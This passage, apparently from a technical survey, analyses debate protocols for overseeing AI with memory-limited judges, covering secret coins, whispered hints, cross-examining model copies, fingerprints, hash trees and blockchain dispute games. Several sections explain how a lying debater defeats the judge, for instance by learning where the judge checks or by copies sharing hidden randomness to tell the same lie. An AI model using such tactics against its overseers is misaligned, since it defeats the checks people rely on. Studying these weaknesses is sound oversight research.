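The judge in the example flips ten coins per run to pick a position, or 50,000 in all. Demirci and Say asked what a judge could do with only on the order of log n coins. Two years later, Demirci and colleagues showed that this many coins are enough for every problem in PSPACE.

Their debate uses the formula game and replaces the recited snapshots with two passes through the formula. In the first pass, the debaters take the variables in the order of the game. Whoever sets a variable states the value of each of its appearances and the bracket it is in. In the second pass, they repeat these statements in the order of the brackets.

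The judge checks two things exactly, using only a few bits of notes. In the first pass, all the appearances of a variable come one after another, so the judge can check that they agree. In the second pass, all the literals in a bracket come together, so the judge can check that each bracket contains a true one. The judge must also check that the two passes contain the same statements, which is the only step that needs coin flips.

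Take the formula in which Alice cheated the judge earlier:

∃x ∃z ∀y: (x ∨ y) ∧ (y ∨ z) ∧ (¬y ∨ ¬z).

Alice sets x and z true, and Bob replies by setting y true, which makes the third bracket false. In the second pass, Alice tries to escape this result by changing her last statement.

| Debater | Literal | Bracket | First pass | Second pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | x | 1 | true | true |
| Alice | z | 2 | true | true |
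| Alice | ¬z | 3 | false | true |
| Bob | y | 1 | true | true |
| Bob | y | 2 | true | true |
| Bob | ¬y | 3 | false | false |

Every bracket is true under the second pass's values, so the judge is inclined to rule for Alice and checks her statements. If the formula had come out false, the judge would have checked Bob's instead, since only the debater who is about to win could have gained by lying. The judge can't store either of Alice's two lists of values, but it can compute a short fingerprint of each as the statements go by, using secret random numbers. The lists differ in one value, so their fingerprints almost certainly differ too, and Bob wins.

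With O(log n) coin flips, the judge finds suitable random numbers with probability 3/4. When it does, two different lists get the same fingerprint with probability of order 1/n. Repeating the debate lowers the remaining error. A debater who says the same things in both passes never fails the check.

This debate is much shorter than the recitation. A formula with 4,000 brackets has at most 12,000 literals, so the debaters make at most 24,000 short statements, which takes less than seven hours at one per second.

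A fixed number of secret coins, the same for every length of question, isn't enough to let the judge settle questions outside P. A judge who tosses three coins is equivalent to one picked at random from eight judges without coins. If each of the eight keeps 25 bits of notes, a single machine with 200 bits can simulate them all at once. It passes every statement to each of them and rules for Alice if more than half of them do. This machine tosses no secret coins and its notes still grow only with log n, so it can settle only questions in P.

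With a·log n coins there are n^a possible judges. Following them all takes polynomial memory, so the argument no longer limits the judge to P. The same calculation covers numbers of coins in between. With log log n coins, for example, there are about log n possible judges. One machine can follow them all with memory of order (log n)², so the judge can settle only questions a computer can answer in time n^O(log n). Unless computers can solve every PSPACE problem that fast, log log n coins aren't enough either.

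### A judge with one pointer

A fixed number of coin flips does help a judge with even less memory. Any log-space machine can be replaced by a machine with fixed memory and several pointers into the question. *Finite State Verifiers with Constant Randomness* (Say and Yakaryılmaz, 2014) uses this to show what a judge with fixed memory and only one pointer can check. At every step, the speaker says what all the pointers would be reading, and the judge secretly follows one of them. The palindrome check is the case with two pointers, one moving in from each end of the text.

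With one speaker and a fixed number of coin tosses, this judge can check exactly the questions in NL. One toss isn't enough, because a judge who errs on one of its two outcomes errs half the time. If the coins are public, a fixed-memory judge who tosses at most polynomially many can check only what it could settle alone.

Adding Bob expands the class of problems the judge can settle from NL to P. Alice reports what the pointers read, and she and Bob each make their own choices. A judge with a fixed number of memory bits and coin flips can therefore settle everything that a log-space judge without secrets can.

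This check had a flaw, which Gezer removed in September 2026. If Alice lied about a pointer the judge wasn't following, the judge would end up following a computation that never took place, and Alice could keep it going forever. The judge had no memory for a clock, so it couldn't end the round, and repetition was useless because later rounds never began. Demirci and colleagues got around this by running the check only once and having the judge rule for Bob outright 7 times in 16. For a machine with eight pointers, true claims then win 56% of the time and false ones lose 51% of the time, which is barely better than guessing.

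In *Constant-Coin Complete-Information Debates for P with Arbitrarily Small Strong Error* (Gezer, 2026), Bob can concede a round. At every step, Alice states all the pointer readings, and Bob either continues or concedes. The judge first checks Alice's statement against the one pointer it is following, and immediately rules for Bob if she lied about it. If the judge finds no lie and Bob has conceded, the round counts for Alice and a new one begins. Alice wins the debate if she gets through all the rounds.

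An honest Bob concedes the round as soon as Alice misreports any pointer. Accusing her wouldn't help, because the judge can't check that pointer, and if the judge took Bob's word for it, a dishonest Bob would accuse her every time. By conceding, the honest Bob stops Alice from dragging the round out and makes her risk another lie in the next one.

If the machine has K pointers, Gezer's bound on the chance that the judge misses a lie in one round is 1 − 1/(2K). For eight pointers this is 15/16, so the judge needs 72 rounds of three coin flips each, 216 in all, to bring the error below 1%. The bound is cautious because it allows for numbers of pointers that coin flips can't choose among with equal probability. Three flips can choose among eight pointers with equal probability, so 35 rounds and 105 flips would be enough.

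When Alice's claim is true, she wins with certainty. But if Alice lies and Bob fails to concede, the judge may run forever, and Gezer leaves open whether any protocol of this kind always halts, whatever the debaters do. Only judges with fixed memory have this problem, since a log-space judge can count the steps and stop.

### When the debaters can see the coins

With public coins, the debaters know the judge's state again, so we can go back to the map, which now has some states where a coin flip determines what happens next. Condon gives a method for solving this map when there is only one speaker, Alice. Let p be the probability that the judge eventually rules for Alice from a given state if she plays as well as possible. In a state with a coin flip, p is the average of its values at the two possible next states. In a state where Alice speaks, p is the larger of those two values. Linear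 programming, a standard method for optimising under linear constraints, finds all these values in polynomial time. A log-space judge with public coins and one speaker can therefore settle only questions in P, even if the conversation has no length limit.

With two debaters, there are also states where Bob speaks and p is the smaller of the two values, so the linear program no longer works. However, Alice loses nothing by always making the same choice in the same state, so a list of her choices, one per state, serves as a proof that she can win. Once her choices are fixed, a linear program can again find Bob's best reply. The problems this judge can decide are therefore all in NP, a bound that Demirci and colleagues credit to Condon.

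A result from October 2026 supports the same conclusion. The map with coins, Alice's states and Bob's states is a simple stochastic game. *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for ℓ∞ Contractions* (2026) gives an algorithm for solving such games in quasipolynomial time, which means n raised to some fixed power of log n. So public coins can't let the judge decide every PSPACE problem unless computers can solve all of those problems in quasipolynomial time.

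The table compares what a log-space judge who hears everything once can settle in a conversation of polynomial length.

| Who speaks | The judge's coins | Questions the judge can settle |
|---|---|---|
| One speaker | none | NL |
| One speaker | public | at least NC, at most P |
| One speaker | secret | NP |
| One speaker whom the judge can question | secret | PSPACE |
| Two debaters | none, or a fixed number of secret ones | P |
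| Two debaters | public | at least P, at most NP |
| Two debaters | secret, order of log n | PSPACE |

Secret coins matter to this judge because its memory is small. A polynomial-time judge who can store the transcript reaches PSPACE with secret coins, public coins or none.

A judge who can question a single speaker can also decide any problem in PSPACE, but the proof fails when the computation consults human judgment. A judge who only listens can decide problems in NP with one debater and in PSPACE with two.

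### Keeping the coins secret

In the 1995 debate, the judge tossed coins after the debaters had finished and then looked up the places the coins selected. A judge who can reread can do this, and so has no coins to hide during the debate. A hear-once judge has to know beforehand what to listen for, so it must toss the coins before the debaters speak and keep the results secret until they finish. In the recitation, the coins for each run must stay hidden until that run ends. In the two-pass debate, the judge uses its random numbers from the first statement to the last, so a leak at any point could help a liar.

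Even a small leak about where the judge is checking can let Bob lie undetected. If he learns only which half of the snapshot the judge is following, and can find a useful lie in the other half, the judge never catches him, however many runs there are. The judge in these protocols is silent, but a person who looks up or writes something down as a particular cell goes by reveals that cell's position.

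The judge also has to make a new random choice in each round. Suppose the judge picked one of Gezer's eight pointers at the start and followed it throughout. If Alice lies about pointer 5 and the debate goes on, she knows the judge isn't following pointer 5, and she can lie about it in every later round. The chance of catching her is still 1 in 8 after 72 rounds. If the judge chooses again each round, Alice can't infer the next choice from having survived the last one.

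The judge also has to choose each position with nearly equal probability, because a liar who knows the judge's habits will aim for the place the judge is least likely to check. Suppose a person picking one of 998 positions in the recitation chooses the first only once in 10,000 times. If Bob can put his lies where only that position exposes them, the judge has about a 39% chance of catching him in 5,000 runs, instead of more than 99% with even choices. People should use dice or a computer's random numbers rather than their own sense of what is random, and an AI judge would need random numbers that the debaters can't reproduce by running a copy of the judge.

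The judge can check the recitation by following three cells because each cell of a snapshot depends on only a few cells of the one before. That may not hold for questions that depend on human judgment. If a step in the program asks a person whether a passage in a contract is ambiguous, the answer depends on the whole passage, so a judge who has followed three letters of it can't tell whether Bob reported the answer correctly. The judge could secretly pick one such step and listen to the whole passage, but it would need enough memory to take the passage in. And if there were a thousand such steps and Bob lied about only one, the judge would catch the lie about once in a thousand runs.

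## A judge who is told things one debater cannot hear

Secret coins work because neither debater knows which part of the debate the judge is checking. The judge doesn't need coins if Bob chooses the part to check and tells the judge privately. Demirci and colleagues compare this to a debate in which Alice is deaf and learns only what Bob writes on a board. She can tell that he has said something to the judge, but not what, while he hears everything she says. A debate has partial information if Bob hides some of his messages from her and zero information if he hides them all. The judge still hears each message only once and says nothing during the debate.

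### Whispering which variable to watch

Take the formula with which Alice cheated the forgetful judge:

∃x ∃z ∀y: (x ∨ y) ∧ (y ∨ z) ∧ (¬y ∨ ¬z).

She set x and z true, Bob set y true, and the third bracket was false. She then said z had been false all along, and the judge had no record to check.

This time Bob whispers "z" before the game starts, and the judge notes the value of z when Alice sets it. After the last move, Alice goes through the brackets and states the value of every literal, including those with Bob's variable. When she reaches the third bracket and says z is false, the judge sees that this contradicts the note and rules for Bob.

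The same debate works for a formula of any size. If the answer is yes, Alice plays well and recites the true values, and no whisper can make her lose. If the answer is no, Bob can play so that some bracket is false under the true values. Alice must then either let that bracket fail or misstate one of its variables. To catch a misstatement, Bob must have already whispered that variable to the judge. With 1,000 variables and 4,000 brackets, the debate takes about 13,000 short statements. The judge needs the 25 bits of notes it used to go through the brackets, plus 11 for the watched variable and its value.

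So a log-space judge who flips no coins can settle every question in PSPACE in a debate of polynomial length. Demirci and colleagues prove this differently. They start with a judge who questions a single speaker and flips secret coins, then replace the flips with results that Bob chooses and whispers to the judge. If the speaker is lying, some results expose the lie, and Bob whispers those.

### How far hidden messages reach

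In a debate of polynomial length, hiding Bob's messages from Alice does not let the judge decide problems outside PSPACE. Alice never hears these messages, so Bob could say "pass" each time and reveal them all after she has finished speaking. A judge who had kept the transcript could then put each message back in its place. Hidden messages therefore add almost nothing for a judge with plenty of memory.

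Messages that one debater cannot hear add much more to what a judge with little memory can decide when the debate has no time limit. The table lists results that John Reif and Gary Peterson published in 1979, as Demirci and colleagues restate them, along with the limits for debates of polynomial length.

| What Alice hears from Bob | Judge with a fixed number of bits, no time limit | Log-space judge, polynomial length | Log-space judge, no time limit |
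|---|---|---|---|
| everything | what a machine with fixed memory can settle alone | P | P |
| some messages | E: time 2^(c·n) for some fixed c | PSPACE | EXPTIME |
| nothing | NSPACE(n): memory proportional to n, with guessing | NP | PSPACE |

EXPTIME, the class of problems solvable in time 2^(n^k) for some fixed k, is larger than P by the time hierarchy theorem, so this gain over public debate doesn't depend on an unproven assumption.

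Demirci and Say left the NP entry open in 2012, but a short argument settles it. If Alice hears nothing, her whole speech is fixed in advance, like a written proof. A computer given the speech can map the judge's states in polynomial time and check whether any whisper makes Alice lose, so the judge can settle only questions in NP. The judge can also settle any question in NP, because Alice can claim that some setting of the variables makes a formula true and recite the values bracket by bracket, while Bob whispers which variable to watch.

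### A long recitation

In the results without a time limit, Alice recites a computation one snapshot at a time. For example, the small program from the previous section can check whether 111 contains an even number of ones. There are three, but Alice claims the number is even and recites E111, ·O11, ··E1 and ···E. The last snapshot should have been ···O.

As she reaches the second cell of the third snapshot, Bob whispers "watch". The judge notes the three symbols that start there, ·E1, and counts four symbols ahead to the same cells in the next snapshot, where it hears ··E. An E that reads a 1 must become an O, so the judge rules for Bob. The judge needs only one recitation, flips no coins and has no chance of error. If the snapshots have 1,000 cells, it needs a 10-bit counter and room for six symbols, even if there are 2^1000 snapshots.

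Alice might try to recite forever, so every snapshot includes a clock that stops the program when time runs out. An endless recitation must get the clock wrong somewhere, and Bob can whisper to the judge at that point.

If only Alice makes choices in the computation, Bob can hide everything he says from her, and this judge can decide every problem in PSPACE. The computations needed for EXPTIME also give Bob choices. He has to announce those openly, because Alice needs them to recite the next snapshot, but he still tells the judge privately where to look.

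A judge with a fixed number of bits can't count the cells in a snapshot when the question can be arbitrarily long, but it can measure them against the question itself. When Bob whispers "watch", the judge moves its pointer to the start of the question and advances it by one character for each symbol Alice recites. If a snapshot is as long as the question, the pointer reaches the end just as Alice returns to the same cell in the next snapshot.

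A fixed number of secret coins raises this judge from NSPACE(n) to PSPACE when Alice hears nothing, and from E to EXPTIME when she hears some messages. But the judge is again barely more accurate than a coin toss. Gezer's remedy for public debates, letting Bob concede a round, doesn't carry over directly because Bob now reports the readings. Alice would have to concede when he lies, but she can't hear him.

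Letting the judge speak makes a much larger difference in theory. Demirci and colleagues show that a judge with fixed memory can then settle every question a computer can settle, even if Bob hears everything Alice says. After each move the judge tosses a coin and announces the result, and heads sends the debaters back to the start. They finish reciting a computation of t symbols only after t tails in a row, which for t = 100 takes about 2.5 × 10³⁰ tosses on average.

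### How Bob knows what to whisper

Bob has to tell the judge what to watch before Alice has said anything false. Demirci and colleagues explain that their theorem still holds because of the order of its quantifiers. When the answer is no, the definition requires that for every strategy Alice might use, Bob has a strategy that wins. Alice's strategy is a fixed rule that determines her next statement from what she has heard. Once that rule and Bob's public moves are fixed, so is the place where she will lie, and one of Bob's possible whispers directs the judge to it. That whisper doesn't have to work against Alice's other strategies.

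We can see the gap in the small formula. Suppose the judge can watch only one variable, and all three have been set to true. Alice can make the third bracket seem true by lying about either y or z.

| | Alice lies about z | Alice lies about y |
|---|---|---|
| Bob whispers z | Bob wins | Alice wins |
| Bob whispers y | Alice wins | Bob wins |

Bob can beat either lie with the right whisper, but neither whisper beats both. If Alice tosses a coin to choose her lie, he wins half the time. If she might lie about any of 1,000 variables, his chance of winning could fall to one in 1,000, no better than if the judge had picked a variable at random.

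Repetition solves this for debates of polynomial length. Bob whispers a random variable in each round, and the judge rules for Alice only if she gets through every round. With 1,000 variables, 4,603 rounds bring a lying Alice's chance of winning below 1%. But those rounds contain about 60 million statements, which would take nearly two years at one per second. The judge's secret random numbers do the same job as Bob's whispers, and the public debate that used them, with two passes through the formula, took less than seven hours.

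Guessing is worse for Bob in the protocols for judges with a fixed number of bits and many coins, because Alice wins if the judge tests a step that Bob has called false and finds it sound. Demirci, Say and Yakaryılmaz (2012), in *Probabilistic verifiers for asymmetric debates*, write that the guarantee disappears if Alice may toss a coin to decide whether to make an error in the next snapshot. They suspect that even a coin Bob can see would remove it, since he has to whisper before she tosses. They leave open the power of debates with such an Alice.

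A public debate doesn't have this problem, even if the judge flips secret coins. Both debaters know everything that has been said and neither knows the coins, so each possible transcript has a definite probability that the judge will rule for Alice. If the debate has limited length, we can find Bob's best strategy by working backwards from the last statement, choosing the highest probability whenever Alice speaks and the lowest whenever Bob does. Bob can use this one strategy against every Alice, including one who tosses coins, because it includes a good reply to anything she might say.

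Gezer's definition also uses the weaker order of quantifiers, in which Bob's strategy can depend on Alice's. But the Bob in that proof only reacts to what he has heard, conceding after a false reading, so the same Bob works against every Alice.

### Questioning separate copies

Barnes and colleagues proposed questioning an earlier copy of a debater to deal with shifting definitions. This is practical with language models because, unlike people, they can be rerun on just the first part of a debate. Under their 2020 rules, a question can have up to 200 characters. Bob can ask it about ten times and choose which answer to show the judge, who doesn't have to read the rest.

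Their example is a debate about counting primes. Alice claims there are five primes up to 10, when there are only four (2, 3, 5 and 7). She says that two of them are "between 5 and 10". If that range includes 5, she has counted 5 twice, and if it doesn't, 7 is the only prime in it. Bob asks a copy what "between" means, and it answers that it means greater than 5 and at most 10, so he knows to attack the count of two. If the copy had included 5, he would have attacked the way Alice added up her counts.

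Brown-Cohen and colleagues require the copies to be independent and unable to communicate. They suggest running the same model several times or, to save compute, deleting the earlier messages from its context. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes the method as erasing the opponent's memory of the debate and asking it to commit to whether a statement is true. The answer then goes back into the main debate.

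Copies can also replace a record that is too long to write. Suppose Alice makes a claim about a program that runs for 2^1000 steps and uses 2^1000 memory cells, so nobody could write out even one snapshot of its memory. Bob can still ask a copy of Alice what cell i contains after step k, because specifying i and k takes only 2,000 bits. The copies don't know how the debate has gone, so if they answer consistently, their answers form a fixed table that nobody has written down. Bob can point to the error in this table, and the judge checks a few entries. If Alice gives a different value in the main debate, Bob shows the judge what her copy said.

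Barnes and colleagues say that this raises debate from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of questions whose "yes" answers have a proof, possibly exponentially long, that a computer can check in exponential time. Hubinger's list in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* also puts debate with cross-examination in a higher class than ordinary debate, which the Google DeepMind paper gives as NEXP. Hubinger claims only that, with optimal play, this kind of debate can reach at least that class. In older work that Demirci and colleagues cite, a polynomial-time judge who separately questions several speakers, all arguing for yes, also reaches NEXP.

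### What the copies must not share

The argument for NEXP assumes that Bob knows how Alice's copies would answer. Barnes and colleagues justify this by making the two debaters copies of each other, so that each knows everything the other knows. If Alice's answers vary, Bob knows the probability of each. This puts him in the same position as the whispering Bob, whose strategy was chosen to fit one particular Alice.

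It is harder for Alice to be unpredictable when Bob can question copies of her. If each copy makes its own random choice, Bob can show the judge two copies giving different answers. But if the copies share a secret random number, they can all tell the same lie and Bob can't predict it. He might know that the table contains a false step but be unable to find it among 2^2000 entries.

The copies therefore must not share memory of the debate or any source of randomness that Bob can't see, such as a common seed or a file they can all read. Deleting messages from the context removes the shared memory, but not necessarily the shared randomness. A copy can also learn something from the question itself. If it is asked whether "the iceberg" includes the air inside it, it can guess roughly what objection is coming.

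Training could push the copies towards this kind of coordination, because Alice does best when her copies agree and surprise Bob. Barnes and colleagues compare the situation to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, in which all four players are copies and teammates lose if they choose different moves. A team that always plays rock loses to paper, and a team whose members each choose at random disagrees two thirds of the time. The researchers think the game has no equilibrium, so training might never converge.

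They also propose a version for people, which they had not tested. Bob's partner leaves the room, later sees only the debate up to the disputed statement, and answers the question afresh. Alice's partner then tries to tell the two answers apart, and Alice's team wins if the guess is right. One reader objected that a blind guess is right half the time, so any team that expects to lose should demand this test.

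Questioning copies of Alice doesn't help with obfuscated arguments, in which she doesn't know which of her claims is false. Her copies don't know either, so they can all answer sincerely and agree.

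## A judge who keeps a short fingerprint of a long record

Most long debates leave a record, but someone other than the judge often holds it. The judge can't assume that Alice, Bob or a storage company will return it unchanged. If the judge can keep a fingerprint of a few hundred bits that nobody else can alter, it will expose almost any change to a record of any practical length. A judge who heard the debate once can then consult the record later.

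Blum, Evans, Gemmell, Kannan and Naor introduced this problem in 1991 as memory checking. A user stores a large memory on an unreliable server and has only a small trusted store. *Memory Checking Requires Logarithmic Overhead*, by Boyle, Komargodski and Vafa, describes the goal as giving the user either the correct value or a failure after every instruction, and almost never a wrong value, so a checker detects damage but can't repair it.

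### A fingerprint from a secret number

The two-pass debate described earlier compared two lists of statements by their fingerprints. The judge can compute one for a whole transcript as follows:

1. Before the debate, pick a prime p and a secret random number r between 0 and p − 1.
2. Give each possible symbol a number from 1 upwards, all smaller than p, and start with F = 0.
3. When a symbol with number a arrives, replace F with F·r + a and keep only the remainder after dividing by p.

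After N symbols a₁, …, a_N, the fingerprint is

F = a₁·r^(N−1) + a₂·r^(N−2) + … + a_N (mod p).

With p = 101, r = 7 and the transcript 3 1 4 1 5, F goes through 3, 22, 57 and 97 and ends at 78. If the holder later returns 3 1 9 1 5, the judge gets 3, 22, 62, 31 and 20, and rejects the copy because 20 does not match 78.

Because the texts differ, subtracting one fingerprint from the other gives a nonzero polynomial in r of degree at most N − 1. Such a polynomial has at most N − 1 roots modulo a prime p, so fewer than N of the p possible values of r let the false copy pass, and the chance of error is below N/p. In the small example, a holder who swaps the second and third symbols changes the fingerprint by 3r²(r − 1), so the swap goes undetected only if r is 0 or 1.

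For a million symbols and the prime 2^61 − 1, the chance is about 4 in 10^13. The judge's notes are r and F, which take 61 bits each.

This guarantee holds even if the holder has unlimited computing power, but r has to stay secret. A holder who knows that r is 7 can lower one symbol by 1 and raise the next by 7 without changing the fingerprint. For example, the text 3 1 3 8 5 also has the fingerprint 78. F has to stay secret too, because anyone who knows the transcript and F can solve for the few values of r that fit. Rejections reveal little about r, since each failed forgery rules out fewer than N values. Even with a million attempts on the million-symbol record, the chance that one succeeds is only about 4 in 10 million.

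Looking something up is slow, though, because to reread one line the judge has to hear the whole record again, note the line as it goes by and check at the end that the fingerprint matches. The judge could instead fingerprint 1,000 blocks of 1,000 symbols separately, which takes about 61,000 bits of notes but cuts the rereading to 1,000 symbols. No method does much better unless it relies on some problem being hard to compute, because the number of secret bits times the number of bits read per look-up must otherwise grow at least in proportion to the length of the record.

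Checking memory that changes takes a little more work. The user can keep one fingerprint of everything written and another of everything read back, then compare the two at the end. Clarke, Gassend and colleagues developed a version of this check that withstands an active attacker, and each update takes only a few hash and exclusive-or operations.

### A hash tree

With the second method, a single look-up takes little work. The method uses a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns a text of any length into 256 bits. Two different texts with the same hash are called a collision. Collisions must exist because there are more texts than 256-bit values, but the method is secure as long as nobody can find one. A blind search for one takes around 2^128 attempts.

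Suppose the record has four lines with hashes h₁ to h₄. Hash the first two together, hash the last two together, and hash the two results into a single value called the root:

root = H( H(h₁, h₂), H(h₃, h₄) ).

The judge keeps only the root. To prove the contents of line 3, the holder sends that line along with h₄ and H(h₁, h₂). The judge hashes the line, hashes the result with h₄, hashes that with H(h₁, h₂), and compares the final hash with the root. The line number fixes which value goes on the left at each level, so the holder can't pass off line 4 as line 3.

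For a record of 2^20 lines, just over a million, the proof contains 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. The judge can compute the root while listening by storing at most one unfinished hash per level, about 5,000 bits in total. Afterwards the judge needs to keep only the 256-bit root. The root doesn't have to be secret, so many judges can share it.

Boyle and colleagues prove that some such logarithmic overhead is unavoidable for a memory that can change. A transcript only grows, so a third method is possible. The judge keeps a secret key and adds to each numbered line a short tag that only the judge can compute. The holder must later return the line with its tag. Because the judge uses each line number only once, the holder has no old version to return.

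| Method | Judge's notes | To reread one line in a million | What the judge must assume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial fingerprint | 122 bits | hear the whole record again | r and F stay secret |
| Hash tree | 256 bits | the line and 20 hashes | nobody can find a collision |
| Tagged lines | a 128-bit key and a line counter | the line and one 128-bit tag | the key stays secret and nobody can forge tags |

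### Rereading through an untrusted holder

In the parity example, if the judge took a fingerprint before Bob spoke, Alice can no longer escape by changing gate 3 after Bob has pointed to gate 4. Her new value doesn't match the fingerprint, so the old one stands and Bob wins.

The same holds for the formula game with 1,000 variables and 4,000 clauses. Once Bob has named a gate, a debater recites the 1,000 moves and the 11,999 gate values again, while the judge notes the three values that matter and checks the fingerprint. The judge needs about 150 bits of notes and hears 26,000 bits in all. If one debater recites a false copy, the judge rejects it and listens to the other's, and the debater who would win on the true record has a reason to supply it.

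A log-space judge who hears each line once can therefore settle every question in PSPACE if it keeps a polynomial fingerprint. The prime needs to grow only as a fixed power of n, so r and F fit in the judge's notes. This agrees with the earlier result for secret coins, since r is a set of secret coin flips.

The hash tree fits the PSPACE theorem less well. The theorem gives the debaters unlimited computing power, and an unlimited Alice could find a collision. Even against a polynomial-time Alice, a hash of order log n bits is too short, because it has only polynomially many values and she can try texts until two match. So the judge needs somewhat longer notes than log-space allows. Collision-resistant hashing also requires P ≠ NP. In practice the difference between 20 and 256 bits hardly matters, but the hash tree supports debate only about questions that debaters with limited computing power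 can argue well.

### Refereeing a computation

With a hash tree, Alice can hash her record herself and announce the root instead of reading the whole record to the judge. The root commits her to every line. But the judge can't tell whether she then gave Bob the full record. One solution is for Bob to run the same computation himself.

Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2011), in *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers*, built a protocol on this idea for a client who pays several servers to run a program. The client gets the right answer as long as one server is honest. Their work calls the client's role refereeing, and it amounts to the halving game with fingerprints in place of snapshots:

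1. Alice and Bob each run the program and announce different final roots, where a root is the hash tree of the program's whole memory.
2. The judge asks both for the root at the midpoint. If the two agree, they first diverge in the second half, and if they differ, in the first.
3. They repeat this until they agree on the root before some step and disagree on the root after it.
4. One of them sends the memory cells that the step uses, with their hash proofs. The judge checks the cells against the agreed root and carries out the step.
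5. The judge replaces any changed cell and hashes its way back up the tree. This gives the correct new root, and whoever announced a different one has lied.

Step 5 lets the judge compute the fingerprint of a very large memory from a few of its cells. A laptop with 16 gigabytes has 2^29 blocks of 256 bits, so proving one block takes 29 hashes, which total less than a kilobyte. In the earlier example of a million steps and 10,000 memory cells, halving took 180,000 bits of notes, but with roots it takes about 800, plus room to check the last step.

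*Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), the journal version of the 2011 paper, describes Quin, a prototype that ran Windows programs on real cloud servers. The paper also gives a one-round protocol for problems in NC that doesn't rely on hashing.

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method to training neural networks. The judge finds the training step at which two trainers diverge, then the first operation within that step where their results differ, such as one matrix multiplication. The judge recomputes only that operation, which takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model. If the trainers save 20 snapshots at each level of the search, they have to redo less than 6% of the training.

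Two honest trainers may get different results because different chips add numbers in different orders. Computers round as they add, so the order matters. In double precision, (10^20 − 10^20) + 1 gives 1, but 10^20 + (−10^20 + 1) gives 0. Arun and colleagues wrote a library that fixes the order, but it takes about 60% more time on a Llama model with a billion parameters. Cryptographic proofs that need no second trainer take at least 10,000 times as much work as the computation itself.

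Debaters can also disagree about facts that no program computes. *Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2025) considers a judge who has to pick the better of two predictive models when checking a single prediction may take a laboratory experiment. Two debaters, one of them honest, report what the experiments show. If their reports differ, the judge checks one disputed value and then relies on the debater who was right about it. When each prediction is either right or wrong, the judge needs only that one check to get a model whose error rate is at most 1 + ε times the better one's, for any ε above zero. But the debaters may need exponential time, which the paper shows is unavoidable in general.

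### Two dispute systems on Ethereum

Halving with fingerprints protects large sums of money on blockchains. Arbitrum and Optimism are "rollups", networks that process transactions outside the Ethereum blockchain, then post the transactions and a fingerprint of the result on it. Ethereum doesn't redo the work. The result stands unless someone disputes it in time, in which case a small program on Ethereum serves as the judge. Arbitrum's current protocol, BoLD, has run on Ethereum since 12 February 2025, according to *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (2025). The table draws on Arbitrum's *BoLD* documentation and on Optimism's *Fault proofs reference*, which gives the defaults for new networks.

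| | Arbitrum | Optimism |
|---|---|---|
| Halvings | up to 68: 26 to find the block, 19 to find a "big step" of 2^23 instructions, 23 to find one instruction | up to 73: the first 30 to find the block, the rest to find one instruction |
| Deadlines | 6.4 days to object, then about as long again to settle | 3.5 days on each side's clock, then 3.5 days before the result counts |
| Deposits | 3,600 ETH to post a result, then 555 and 79 ETH at the two finer levels | 0.08 ETH for a move at the top, 60 ETH at the bottom, about 691 ETH for all the moves of a full game |

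Arbitrum allows up to 68 halvings, enough to narrow a dispute over about 3 × 10^20 instructions to one, which Ethereum runs. The honest side posts at most around 60 transactions, each using about half a million units of gas, Ethereum's measure of computing work. Together they would roughly fill one block under the early 2025 limit, and Ethereum adds a block every 12 seconds. Arbitrum's *BoLD FAQ* estimates that a validator's heaviest stage of computing costs about $2.50 on a rented server.

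The deposits are much larger than these costs because they deter false disputes, which delay everyone's withdrawals. Honest parties get their deposits back and dishonest ones lose them. Arbitrum calculates that attackers must spend $6.46 for every dollar that defenders spend.

In *BoLD*, Alvarez, Arneson and colleagues (2024) estimate that an honest party could make all its moves in several hours. The deadlines are longer to allow for an attacker who can block messages to Ethereum for up to a week. A judge who rules against a silent debater has to be sure that nobody prevented that debater from speaking.

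Alvarez and colleagues also describe a weakness in Arbitrum's original game. An attacker could back the correct result, then lose on purpose by defending it badly. The loss disqualified that player but did not settle whether the result was correct, so each honest party had to back the result with its own deposit and fight its own disputes. In BoLD, each side commits at the start to the whole history of the computation, with a hash tree over its intermediate states. This commitment determines every correct move, so another honest party can take over if one drops out. An AI debate judge who sees Alice lose has the same problem as the original game, since Alice may have argued badly for a true answer.

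*Looking for Attention* (2025) points out that these systems also need at least one honest validator who checks results and is ready to start a dispute. When nobody cheats, checking earns nothing, so validators are tempted to stop, and then cheating becomes safe. Similarly, if Alice is nearly always right, Bob could lose the habit of checking.

The last step of a blockchain dispute is one machine instruction. Optimism's *Fault Dispute Game* specification has a player submit the state before the instruction, with hash proofs for the memory it reads. A smart contract then runs the instruction, and anyone else who runs it gets the same result. When the last step is a person's opinion of a passage in a legal contract, a hash tree can still guarantee that the person is reading the right passage, but two people may disagree about it.

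### A fingerprint is not a summary

A fingerprint lets the judge verify what a debater said, but it doesn't help the judge find the part that matters. If one of a million lines contains a mistake, a debater has to name the line, because the judge can't locate it from a 256-bit fingerprint. A summary shows the judge which points seem important, but the judge can't tell from the summary alone whether it is accurate.

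A summary also leaves things out, and a liar can exploit the gaps. Suppose the judge of the 1,000-variable formula game writes down 900 of the values. If Alice can see that list, she can lie about one of the other 100 without being caught. If she can't see it, the judge catches a single random lie 90% of the time. A fingerprint has no such gaps because changing any line changes the fingerprint.

It matters who writes the summary. If the judge writes it, it is part of the judge's notes, so the limits on a hear-once judge apply however well written it is. The same limits apply to a language model that condenses its own context to save space. The debaters can't correct mistakes in a summary the judge keeps private. If the judge shows it to them, they can object, but they also learn what it omits.

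When Alice writes the summary, it is a claim like any other. She will choose the wording that suits her, so the judge needs a way to test it, and the root of a hash tree provides one. Suppose the record is a million lines of testimony about a drug:

- Alice writes that no witness questioned the dose. Bob needs one line to refute her, which he sends with its 20 hashes.
- Alice writes that the second witness approved the dose. She has to produce the line, and Bob can produce the next one, in which the witness adds "for adults".
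- Alice writes that 40 witnesses approved it. Bob says the number is too high, and they halve the record, with Alice stating a count for each half, until the judge reads a single witness's testimony.

Supplying context also takes few hashes. Sixteen neighbouring lines that form one branch of the tree need only 16 in total. But Alice can write a summary in which every sentence is true and the emphasis is misleading. Bob can show the judge the line she left out, but the judge then has to decide whether it matters, and a fingerprint cannot show that.

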